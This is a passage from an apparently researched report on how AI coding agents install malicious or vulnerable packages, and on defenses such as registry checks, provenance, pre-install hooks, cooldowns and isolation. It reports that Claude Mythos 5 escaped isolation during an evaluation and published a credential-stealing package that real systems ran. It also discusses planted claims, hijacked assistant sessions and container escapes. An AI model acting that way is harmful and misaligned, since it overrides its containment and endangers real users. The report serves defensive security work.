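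A newer study found a smaller difference in the same direction. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, scanned commits from 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and adjusted for differences between projects. Agents introduced known vulnerabilities in dependencies at 1.10 times the human rate per changed line of dependency files (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.15). The equivalent ratio in Singla and colleagues' data is 1.5, but they counted selected packages, so the lower ratio doesn't prove that agents improved. Xia and Miller's data also end before the newest models were released. Their results do make it less likely that the choice of projects explains all of the difference Singla and colleagues found.

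### Errors without a known attacker

None of these studies can show whether anyone deceived an agent. A manifest records the version an agent chose, but not whether that choice came from the model's memory, the user's request, an outdated tutorial or a planted claim. Singla and colleagues' check for published flaws would also miss many successful attacks, because a malicious package that nobody has reported yet has no entry in a vulnerability database and would be counted as safe.

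The 2.46% rate from the pull requests measures how often agents end up with a known-vulnerable version in ordinary work, where safer versions are usually available. Bagmar and Saraf's laboratory tests instead measured whether agents would object to a vulnerable version that the project already specified, and the agents never rejected one before installing it.

That ordinary error rate helps in interpreting attacks. Suppose researchers show agents a false claim about a library, and the agents then choose known-vulnerable versions in 5% of cases. If the agents would have done so in 2.5% of cases without the claim, it caused only half of the bad choices. Similarly, a company that finds a vulnerable version in an agent's pull request can't assume an attack, since an ordinary mistake could have produced it.

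## Signals that reveal a bad package or a planted claim

A manifest seldom shows why an agent chose a package, but the package itself may show that the choice was bad. A program can check some signs before installation, such as whether the package exists and who built it. Other signs appear in the text that recommended the package or in what the agent does next. All of these signs miss some attacks, and most also flag legitimate packages.

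### Existence in the registry

The simplest check is to look up the requested package name in the registry. If it isn't there, the name is wrong or the package comes from a private server. The check catches an invented name only until somebody registers it.

The result of a registry check can change within hours. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) describes a security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet after its isolation failed. The model read setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package, so it created a package with that name, containing credential-stealing code, and published it on PyPI. It reasoned as if the environment were a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

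Raj and Sahu measured how much an existence check leaves for other checks to catch. They gave 300 Python requests, about a third of them worded to provoke invented names, to Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a developer's own computer. When the model kept failing on a request, they passed it to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. A program extracted package names from the code and looked each one up on PyPI, and a classifier then judged the registered names.

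The program returned 823 verdicts, 179 of which flagged a package. In 89 of those cases, the package did not exist on PyPI. In the other 90, the package existed but the classifier labeled it suspicious, so an existence check alone would have missed them.

Many of the 90 flags were probably false alarms, however. Raj and Sahu call the packages squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect each one. Thirty-six of the flags were for "pil", the name programmers use to import the image library Pillow. Another 18 were for the import names of five other well-known projects, including faiss and scikit-image. Code that imports these names is correct as long as the developer installs the right package. Using the same name in an install command would be a mistake, but the published counts don't separate imports from install commands.

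The program had a table for translating import names into package names, but it used the table only when PyPI had no package under the import name. Otherwise, an attacker could have registered a package under an import name and had it approved automatically. This precaution is sensible, but it causes false alarms about correct code.

The number of maintainers on PyPI and whether the package linked to GitHub supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. A one-line rule that flagged any package lacking a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did as well as the classifier. But PyPI's public interface normally hides the number of maintainers, so the count is zero for many legitimate projects. Raj and Sahu expect the classifier to flag new legitimate packages for months after publication. They did not test it against attackers who fill in convincing details, and adding a GitHub link takes little effort.

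### Similarity to a known name

A program can detect typosquatting by counting the characters that differ between a requested name and the names of popular packages. *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (2024) describes a package whose name differed from a genuine one by a single look-alike character. The package stole login keys and went undetected for a year. A program can catch this substitution, which a person may overlook, because the two characters have different codes.

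Checking for names similar to those of known packages does little to catch slopsquatting, because most names that models invent are not close misspellings of real ones. The check can also flag legitimate packages, especially extensions named after the library they extend.

### Age and downloads

A package published last week with almost no downloads deserves a closer look, particularly if an agent describes it as a standard tool. Churchill (2026) recounts in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that an engineer at the software company Softjourn was about to install a package an agent had recommended, but stopped after seeing that its repository was only days old. The package contained malware. This is a secondhand account of one case, so it doesn't show how often the sign works.

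A package's age and popularity are weak evidence that it is safe. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023 and became known only in 2026. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole cloud credentials, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and had 37,100 downloads. Lanyado's experiment with an empty package showed that download counts also include downloads by automated scanners.

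An old package name can have a new owner. PyPI allows a new owner to take over an unmaintained package, and event-stream changed hands without notice to its users. The age of the release is a separate signal. It would have flagged the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM, both long-established packages, but not malware that had been available for three years.

### Package source

The install command, the manifest and the package manager's settings together determine where a package comes from. A program can compare that source with a list of approved ones, without judging whether a README's explanation sounds reasonable. This can reveal dependency confusion and installs from an attacker's server, which most of the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments accepted.

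A dependency's type of source matters as well as its address. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a dependency fetched from a Git repository could include settings that ran code during installation, even if the user had disabled install scripts. npm 12 blocks Git dependencies by default.

A source check misses any malicious package on the official registry, where most of the documented attacks took place. It also needs an accurate list of approved sources. Many companies run private package servers, and if the list omits them, the check will flag ordinary installs.

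### Advisories and malware history

Published advisories list known flaws in particular releases, and some also cover malicious packages. Checking them would reveal the known-vulnerable versions that every agent installed in Bagmar and Saraf's setup experiment. This signal would help most against that attack, because an old release of a popular library has the right name, a trusted source and a good reputation.

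Advisories cover only what somebody has reported. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories still missed some of eight malicious npm packages after three years.

A related check is whether a registry has ever removed malware under the same name. Models suggest some names with this history. The check cannot detect the first attacker to use a name, and it can flag a harmless placeholder that the registry put there after removing the malware.

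### Provenance

Provenance is verifiable information about who built a package, from what source and by what process. npm creates it through trusted publishing, in which a maintainer specifies the repository and workflow that may publish a package. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that npm accepts releases only from that workflow. The workflow authenticates with a short-lived token, so there is no permanent password to steal. npm also attaches a signed record of the build.

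A package's release record can show that a release bypassed the project's usual process, as the malicious axios releases did. A program that checked whether each new release was published the same way as the last would have flagged them.

Missing provenance is a weaker warning sign when a package has never had any. npm does not generate provenance for packages built from private repositories, and InfoQ (2026) notes that trusted publishing remains optional and projects have adopted it unevenly.

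Valid provenance can mislead too. In June 2026, Bloom Security told GitHub, which owns npm, about a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm initially recorded only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. The resulting release had a valid provenance record that named the attacker's repository.

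Comparing the record with the project's current address would have caught this if the maintainer had moved the project and updated the package's page. If the page still gave the old address, the record would have matched it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the maintainer had authorized a repository but never published from it, because the first successful release tied the permission to the permanent number. Since October 2, 2026, unused permissions expire after 48 hours. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw before then.

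Attackers have produced valid provenance in other ways. Proulx (2026) describes an attack on Red Hat's npm packages in which every trust control passed. The publishing permission named a workflow file but did not restrict it to a protected branch, so the attackers could publish from a temporary branch. The provenance correctly recorded that branch, but nobody checked it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance, from September 2026.

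Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* correctly notes that provenance shows where a build took place but not whether anyone authorized it. In the Red Hat case, a program that checked only for a valid provenance record would have approved the malware. Comparing the recorded branch with the project's normal release branch could have stopped it.

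### Plugins pinned to a reviewed version

Agents also install plugins, which can include skills, commands and scripts. A marketplace can review a plugin and pin it to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, so any later change should be detectable. In September 2026 the security company AIR reported Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this check in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

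AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified which version they had received. In Git, the same string can identify a commit or name a branch, and a branch's owner can change its contents. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to deliver different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw.

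The remedy is to compare the code on disk with the pin after fetching it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by September 21, Microsoft had not, and Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring it. The flaw was especially serious in Claude Code and Codex, which update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that was harmless at installation could later change without the user doing anything.

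AIR sells a protected marketplace and so has an interest in making the flaw sound alarming, but the two companies' fixes support its account. The attacker also needed control of a repository behind a plugin people already used. A verified pin is still much better than none. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, anyone who reruns an install gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

### Package contents and dependencies

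A program can inspect a package's code for signs of malware, such as commands that download and run another program. This can reveal an attack even when the package's name, age and source look normal. *PYPILINE* (Pang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 9,408 malicious and 14,005 benign Python packages. The program combined each package's Python files into one document and asked a language model, aided by a list of 300 functions that malware often uses, whether the code was malicious.

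The table gives the results with different models. Precision is the share of flagged packages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that the program flagged:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, without the list | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.9% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.0% | 61.7% |
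| Doubao 2.0 mini | 39.2% | 43.4% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the list. About 40% of the test packages were malicious, so flagging every package would have given a precision of about 40%. GLM-4.7's precision was barely higher than that, and Doubao's was lower.

The result for GPT-5 nano is impressive but covers fairly easy cases. Pang and colleagues counted a package as benign if it was more than 90 days old and had over 1,000 downloads, so the test left out new benign packages, which are probably harder to judge. The same rule could have counted long-lived malware as benign. Nearly nine in ten of the malicious packages ran code during installation, so the test is weaker evidence about malware like PromptMink's, which ran only when a program called one of its functions. Pang and colleagues' program also reads only Python files, so it would miss code hidden in a binary file,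 as in the xz Utils backdoor.

A useful check would have to cover everything the install would fetch, because the malware may be in a package's dependencies, as with PromptMink's lures. *DySec* (2025) reports that detection methods in general struggle with threats deep in a chain of dependencies.

Registries can inspect a package's contents before anyone downloads it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that maintainers who stage a release for approval can now approve it only after a malware scan. But staging is optional, so an attacker who controls a package may publish without it.

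### False alarms when bad packages are rare

A detector that works well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because malicious packages are much rarer in ordinary work than in tests. Suppose that agents request 100,000 packages, one in a thousand of which is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 99 malicious packages and 1,998 legitimate ones. These inputs are invented, although Pang and colleagues' figures imply a similar false-alarm rate of about 2.3%.

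| | Packages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,097 |

Of the 2,097 alarms, 1,998 (95%) are false. A developer who investigated them all would find about one malicious package per 21 alarms, and might stop looking after the first dozen false ones.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare malicious packages are. DySec cites reports that had identified 1.2% of all PyPI packages as malicious by July 2024. At that rate, 62% of the alarms would be false. But agents mostly install popular packages, so the malicious share of their requests is probably far lower than 1.2% and may be well below 0.1%.

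A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher detection rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest packages, the 99 correct alarms would come with about 10 false ones. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found false-alarm rates of 15% to 97% in existing tools. Registry administrators consulted for the paper considered even 0.01% too high, given the number of releases they handle. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites more recent rates of 15% to 30% and over 4,000 false alerts a week for analysts to check.

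Requiring two signals to agree would also help. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag 98 malicious packages and only 40 honest ones. But real signals overlap. A new honest package is likely to have few downloads, sparse metadata and no track record, so three warnings about it may be no stronger evidence than one.

### Disagreement between project files

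A project describes its dependencies in several places, so if an attacker changes only one of them, the contradiction can reveal the change. Agents seem good at spotting this, since they handled Bagmar and Saraf's contradictory README correctly every time. A mismatch between a release and its public source code is a similar warning sign, and one helped users recognize the Ultralytics malware.

An attacker can avoid leaving a contradiction between files by changing every relevant file, or by adding a package source to a requirements file when no other file mentions sources. Legitimate projects also contain contradictions when somebody updates the code but not the documentation. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens, so the signal's false-alarm rate is unknown.

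### Signs in the text and in the agent's behavior

A planted claim can recommend a package that looks normal by every check so far. The text and the agent's actions then offer a few further signs, most of which researchers have tested only indirectly:

| Sign | Tested or only recommended |
|---|---|
| A claim with no independent source | Recommended; no experiment has measured how many planted claims it reveals |
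| An install outside the task | Tested in one scenario: no agent followed an error message's suggestion to install an extra package |
| A new package source | Tested as something agents should notice, and most did not |
| A removed security check | Tested with AI reviewers, which often noticed it, though misleading descriptions still persuaded them |
| Process records that link an install to an agent | Used in the field, with no published error rate |

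Trent recommends checking any package an agent suggests against an independent source, but deciding what counts as independent is difficult. An invented package name that people had copied into 237 repositories would seem well supported to anyone who searched for it. The agent's own assurance is even weaker evidence if an attacker controls the conversation. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant, in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant session and the assistant then recommended a malicious package.

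A second model may share the first one's mistakes. In Raj and Sahu's test, the larger Llama model also failed on 71 of the 85 requests it took over from the smaller one. Some of these failures were probably repeated false alarms about correct import names, but both models also invented many of the same packages. Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from a different family but did not test this. Churilov found that models from four companies invent some of the same names, which suggests that switching families would help only partly.

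A registry lookup is a more independent check than another opinion. TechRadar reported that companies' llms.txt files included unclaimed package names. A lookup would have shown that these packages did not exist, but only until somebody registered the names.

Process records, like those from the llms.txt field test, describe an install that has already started or finished. They can help a company find other affected machines, but they don't show whether the package was bad.

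Companies have begun to collect such records on a large scale. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. The article also gives two to three direct installs a day for developer machines, which fits the 350 only if the daily figure is per agent. Bloom sells security software and has published no way to check its counts. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the trusted publishing flaw, but an exposed package was not necessarily malicious.

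If the figure of 350 is roughly right, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of honest packages would interrupt each developer about seven times a month. Reusing earlier verdicts would reduce that number, since agents install many of the same packages repeatedly, but every new release would still need to be checked.

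## Tests of defenses

Warning signs of a bad package protect users only if someone or something acts on them. The weakest defenses rely on the model or a person to do this. Stronger ones use a fixed program that can block a command regardless of the model's assessment, and the strongest limit what malicious code can reach once it runs.

### Instructions to the agent

The cheapest defense is an extra sentence in the prompt. Bagmar and Saraf tried three such sentences on the three Codex models. The vaguest asked the agent to be careful about security. A more specific one told it to verify package names and sources, and the most specific told it to flag the settings that add outside package sources. They tested each against a source hidden in the requirements file and against a release with a published flaw:

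| Instruction | Hidden source caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful | 33% | 0% |
| Verify names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag outside sources | 93% | 0% |

Each percentage covers 15 runs, so the results for the last two instructions differ by a single run. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the hidden source in 9 of 30 runs without any instruction, so the vague instruction may have had no effect. The two specific instructions improved detection by more than this baseline can explain, but the most specific one described the attack in advance. Its result shows that the models can follow a rule about sources and gives little evidence of how they would handle tricks that the rule doesn't mention.

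None of the three instructions mentioned versions, so Bagmar and Saraf wrote another that told the agent to check every pinned version for known flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusals rose from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. They conclude that an instruction makes an agent cautious only about the kind of risk it mentions. That is plausible, but they tested this instruction on Sonnet and the others on the Codex models, so some of the difference could come from the models. They also used only one vulnerable release.

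They did not report how often the instructions made agents object to legitimate installs. Instructions helped less in other experiments. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, security rules produced more warnings but no clear drop in thefts. A general instruction to avoid risky patterns only slightly reduced the insecure logging that Peng and colleagues induced in Kimi K2.

### Reviews after installation

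An agent that misses an attack during setup can often find it when asked to check. Bagmar and Saraf had Sonnet 4.6 set up the project whose README pointed to an attacker's server, then asked it for a quick security review of what it had installed. Sonnet installed the malicious package in all ten runs and identified it in all ten reviews. Opus 4.8 refused to install it.

The package's code had already run by the time of the review. Deleting the package wouldn't recover any credentials the code had sent out, so the developer would have to replace every credential the agent's process could read. A late review is more useful for package versions with known vulnerabilities, which normally do no harm until the program uses the flawed code.

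The test probably makes the review look more effective than it is, because the request ended by asking whether anything looked off, which hints at a problem. Bagmar and Saraf also did not report results for the same request on clean installations. They recommend that harnesses run such a review by default, but only in addition to a check before the install.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each command lets them block it before any code runs. But Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that people approve nearly every prompt, and even most of the plainly dangerous commands.

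The person approving an install may also lack the information needed to object. A command that installs everything in a requirements file looks the same whether or not the file contains an extra package source. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that harnesses read the file first and show the user every source it adds. They didn't test whether people would then reject more bad installs.

### Training and retrieval against invented names

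Developers can try to stop models from inventing package names. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and three other researchers called adaptive unlearning. It looks up names in the registry to label them as real or invented, then trains the model to avoid the invented ones.

The method depends on how well the registry separates honest packages from attackers' packages. If an attacker registers a package name that the model invented before training begins, the lookup labels the name as real, and training does not discourage the model from using it. The researchers call this "oracle poisoning". People seldom register invented names, so the problem would affect few names, but those few include any that an attacker is already using.

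Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene while it answers. Sharma and colleagues cite a comparison of seven such methods by Djire and colleagues. In that comparison, letting the model retrieve documentation reduced invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. However, retrieval also exposes the model to any false documentation in the collection.

### A check before every pip install

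Bagmar and Saraf built a pre-install check as a hook for Claude Code, in about 400 lines of Python. The hook intercepts pip installs before they run, including those made through uv, a newer Python package manager, and ignores every other command. It extracts the package names, versions and sources, opens any requirements file the command refers to, and applies seven checks:

1. It compares each name with those of popular packages, looking for a one-character difference, two swapped letters or a changed separator such as a missing hyphen.
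2. It looks up whether the package exists on PyPI.
3. It flags packages first published less than 30 days ago.
4. It flags any source other than PyPI and PyPI's test registry, and any option that tells pip to trust a server without verifying its identity.
5. It searches requirements files for sources and pinned versions that the command itself doesn't show.
6. It flags commands that load a different pip settings file.
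7. It looks up each pinned version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, and flags it if a later release fixes a known flaw.

A single hit blocks the command. The hook returns its reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or tell the user. The hook never changes the command. If a version is vulnerable, the hook also returns the lowest release that contains the fix.

The hook caught ten of the eleven scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf tested it on. It missed the error message that recommended an unnecessary package, because that package exists on PyPI and the command looks normal. Every agent had caught that attack by reasoning about where the suggestion came from. But the agents had all installed the vulnerable versions, which the hook catches with a database lookup, so the hook and the agents' reasoning complement each other.

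Bagmar and Saraf wrote the seven checks with these scenarios in mind, and they acknowledge that the result reflects how they built the hook rather than how it would handle new attacks. They also note that the hook doesn't inspect commands such as `uv sync`, which install a project's dependencies without naming any package. They say a production version should examine the full list of packages about to be installed instead of the text of the command.

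To get a first estimate of how often the hook raises false alarms, they ran its name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. The hook wrongly flagged five (0.5%), each because its name is one character different from another popular package's (tomli and toml, for example). This was an easy test, since popular packages are well established and come from PyPI. It did not cover new packages, legitimate old versions or packages from companies' private servers. A company with its own server would have to add it to the hook's list of trusted sources, or the hook would block routine work.

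### Requiring the latest release

Sharma and colleagues built a different check, YUL, to stop agents from using outdated package versions. YUL inspects changes to a manifest before the agent saves them, as well as install commands that specify a version. It looks up each package in its registry and blocks the change if an exact pin is older than the latest release, if a range excludes the latest release, or if the package doesn't exist. It then sends the agent a correction and checks the next attempt the same way.

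The researchers tested YUL on the 60 tasks that had shown how often agents declare outdated versions, and ran each task three times per agent. Both agents still started out with an outdated version about as often as without YUL (29% of runs for Opus 5.5 and 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), but they usually corrected it:

| | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
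| Valid runs with YUL | 144 | 148 |
| Runs with an outdated version at first | 42 | 54 |
| Corrected to the latest release | 39 (93%) | 52 (96%) |
| Not corrected | 3 | 2 |

Only about 2% of Opus's valid runs and 1% of DeepSeek's remained uncorrected. Sharma and colleagues call this a guarantee, which slightly overstates it. In two runs, Opus declared the version in a part of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read. In another, it needed an older release for compatibility.

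YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek suspected that the recommendation was a prompt injection. It thought one genuine version number "doesn't sound real". It usually verified the recommendation and accepted it, but in two runs it did not, and these were its two failures. Opus never voiced this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat hook messages as if they came from the user, whereas OpenCode presented the same message as an error from an ordinary tool. DeepSeek's caution was reasonable in that situation, since an agent that obeyed every unexplained instruction in a tool's output would be easy to deceive.

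YUL can also block dependencies with invented names. In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent complied, and YUL blocked the change. Like any existence check, YUL would have accepted the package if someone had registered the name.

The study counted versions but did not report whether the finished programs worked with them. A newer version is also not always safer. Bagmar and Saraf's hook accepts an older release with no known flaw, while YUL rejects it.

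### The conflict with cooldowns

YUL's rule conflicts with cooldowns, which block new releases until others have had time to find malware in them. Suppose a library's version 3 came out this morning. If the agent pins version 2, YUL rejects the pin and recommends version 3, but a package manager with a seven-day cooldown refuses to install version 3. An agent subject to both rules may be unable to finish.

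A version range can resolve this. YUL accepts "version 2 or later" because the range includes version 3, and the package manager can install version 2 until the week is over. YUL could also compare pins with the newest release that has passed the cooldown. Sharma and colleagues tested neither approach. They mention cooldowns mainly for their drawback, which is that a project keeps running old code while it waits.

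In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a guide to writing instructions for AI code assistants. According to Sharma and colleagues, it recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release". This instruction addresses the problem of agents recalling outdated versions from training, but an agent that followed it literally could install a malicious release within hours of its publication. The guide came out shortly before most package managers began to offer cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases. pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm, added them in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

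### How quickly malicious releases disappear

A cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware before the delay ends. Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, argues that this usually happens within hours. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists how long the malicious releases in five recent attacks were available:

| Attack | Time available | Date |
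|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Half an hour | May 2026 |
| Bitwarden CLI | About an hour and a half | April 2026 |
| axios | 2 to 3 hours | March 2026 |
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | August 2025 |
| node-ipc | Under a day | May 2026 |

A one-day cooldown would have blocked all five releases. AWS adds that several of them had valid provenance, so a provenance check alone would have let them through. The delay could matter to many companies, since Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

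This sample of attacks favors cooldowns because the attackers mostly took over established packages, where many users and researchers were likely to notice something odd. Malware in obscure packages can go undetected for much longer. *CHASE* cites a package that stole cloud credentials from PyPI users for more than three and a half years. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 219 previously undetected malicious packages on PyPI, with a total of 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of about 180 each. Some were probably available for much longer than a week.

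Malicious packages can remain available after they are removed from the main registry. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors, which are copies of the registry run by other organizations. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious packages for the language Go, whose tools usually download code through a proxy that keeps its own copies. At least 1,577 artifacts had entered the proxy before their source disappeared from GitHub, and the malicious code often remained available from the proxy long afterward.

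A cooldown therefore protects well against a hijacked release of a popular library. It is weaker against a planted claim that recommends the attacker's own package, because the attacker can publish the package a month before planting the claim. PromptMink's lure packages stayed on npm for months. Datadog warns that as cooldowns become more common, attackers may program their malware to wait before doing anything suspicious.

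*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, because people who wait depend on others to install first and get hacked. This is partly right, since a crash on a researcher's machine exposed the LiteLLM malware, and a universal delay might have postponed that discovery. But scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone has installed it. How much a universal delay would slow detection depends on how many attacks scanners find on their own, which the published timelines mostly don't report.

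### Costs and gaps of waiting

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that Jurković put between one company's employees and the public registries to enforce a seven-day delay on new releases. In the first 12 days, it refused 71 downloads. The ones Jurković checked were normal releases of well-known JavaScript tools. Such refusals are expected because the rule is based only on a release's age. The package manager can often use an older release instead.

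A local cooldown setting is easier to bypass than a company proxy. AWS documents an option that turns the delay off for a single command, and an agent with terminal access could use it. The delay also doesn't apply to installs from a lockfile (which records the exact version of every package) or from a requirements file with pinned versions. This matters when an agent sets up a copied project, because the project's author has already chosen the versions.

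Some cooldowns fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a project whose cooldown had no effect because the setting was misnamed. AWS notes that older versions of pip silently ignore the setting, and Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions an old version of pnpm that did the same in the Nx attack. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for unrecognized settings.

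Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had chosen a cooldown for Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, by the end of April 2026. The most common delay was seven days, and none of the 135 had dropped the cooldown completely. They didn't test whether the delay prevented any attacks. Their count is also out of date because, according to Nesbitt, Dependabot has applied a three-day delay by default since August.

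### An urgent fix for LiteLLM

LiteLLM's users faced both dangers within about a month. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases, so it was safer to wait before updating. In April, the maintainers fixed a serious flaw in LiteLLM Proxy, a server program in the same package. The flaw let strangers reach the server's database without a valid key, so users needed to update quickly.

Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, dates the fix to April 19. LiteLLM says that it released the fix, version 1.83.7, before publishing an advisory. The first known attack came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory entered a global database, according to Paganini. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported the attack on April 27, so it took place no later than that day. The rules would have worked out as follows:

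| Rule | Malicious release in March | Fix available from |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the latest release | Installs it | April 19 |
| One-day cooldown | Blocks it | April 20 |
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks it | April 22 |
| Seven-day cooldown | Blocks it | April 26 |
| Seven-day cooldown, lifted for security fixes | Blocks it | April 26 or publication of the advisory, whichever came first |

A one-day cooldown would have ended at least 12 hours before the first known attack, because the fix came out before the advisory and the attack came more than 36 hours after the advisory. A seven-day cooldown would have ended about a day before the attack at best, and possibly after it began. One day would have been the better choice in both of LiteLLM's emergencies, though a week gives more time to find malware that is harder to notice.

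An exception for security fixes removes most of the conflict between delaying updates and patching quickly. Nesbitt reports that the update bots Dependabot and Renovate and the Elixir package manager Hex can now lift the delay when a security advisory is published. AWS provides scripts that find packages with known flaws and bypass the delay only for those. The decision to bypass the delay should rest on an advisory database, not on claims of urgency in a README or issue, since attackers make such claims too.

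Governments can set deadlines of less than a week for addressing a vulnerability. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the cybersecurity agency CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8 and set a deadline of May 11. The fix was 19 days old by then, so a seven-day cooldown would have been over. If a fix came out on the day of such a listing, an organization with a seven-day cooldown would need an exception to install it by the deadline.

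### Allow-lists

An allow-list blocks everything that hasn't been approved. The source check in Bagmar and Saraf's hook is an allow-list of three PyPI addresses. It caught both the dependency confusion scenario and the attacker's server, which had fooled most agents. For wider use, they propose that agents install without asking from private registries the user has configured, ask about unknown sources, and reject unencrypted ones. They didn't test this scheme on real company projects, where the difficulty would be keeping the list complete. A list of approved sources also doesn't block malicious packages on PyPI itself.

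npm 12 applies the same principle to install scripts. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, explains that npm records the approved packages in the project's package.json, which developers are meant to share with the rest of the code. Anyone who copies a project should therefore review the approvals that come with it. pnpm has moved some decisions about trust out of project files altogether. According to Nesbitt, a project can no longer redirect the user's credentials to another server.

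Blocking install-time code could stop many of today's attacks from working as designed. Of the 219 malicious packages identified in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program first imported them. But those packages were on PyPI, which npm's new rule doesn't cover, and attackers can move their code out of the installation step, as the attackers behind PromptMink did.

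A blocklist permits every package except those known to be malicious. Nesbitt reports that Composer, the package manager for PHP, now uses one by default and that uv offers one as an option. Blocklists rarely interrupt anyone, but they can't catch an attack that nobody has reported.

### Isolation and limited credentials

Isolation limits the damage from a bad install, on the assumption that the other defenses, which are meant to prevent one, will eventually fail. The developer runs the agent in a container or virtual machine with access only to the project, and supplies only the credentials the task requires. If the agent then follows a deceptive README and installs malware, the malware can't steal keys that were never in the environment.

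Isolation is strong protection in principle, but the experiments with planted claims did not measure it. It can also fail, as it did in the evaluation where Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and published a malicious package. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Marchand and colleagues on how often leading models can escape from containers. They also cite a system by Yan that saves snapshots of the file system so that users can undo an agent's destructive actions, though a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already left the machine.

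Isolation protects the developer's machine better than it protects the project. If an agent in a container adds a malicious package to the manifest and the developer merges the change, the next person to install the project may do so outside a container, so the manifest still needs to be checked before the merge.

### Checks on insecure code

Package checks can't detect a false claim about secure coding, because every package involved may be genuine. Ordinary functional tests are also weak protection. The altered bug reports from Peng and colleagues led to insecure patches that passed all the project's tests. A security test that attempts the forbidden action is more useful, such as requesting a document as the wrong customer in the invoice example. But somebody has to know which action to forbid, and the test must run on the whole system because a test of one part may miss a check that takes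 place elsewhere.

A code scanner doesn't use the author's explanation, so a misleading pull request description can't affect its results. But without that context, it may flag a permission check as missing when a gateway already performs it.

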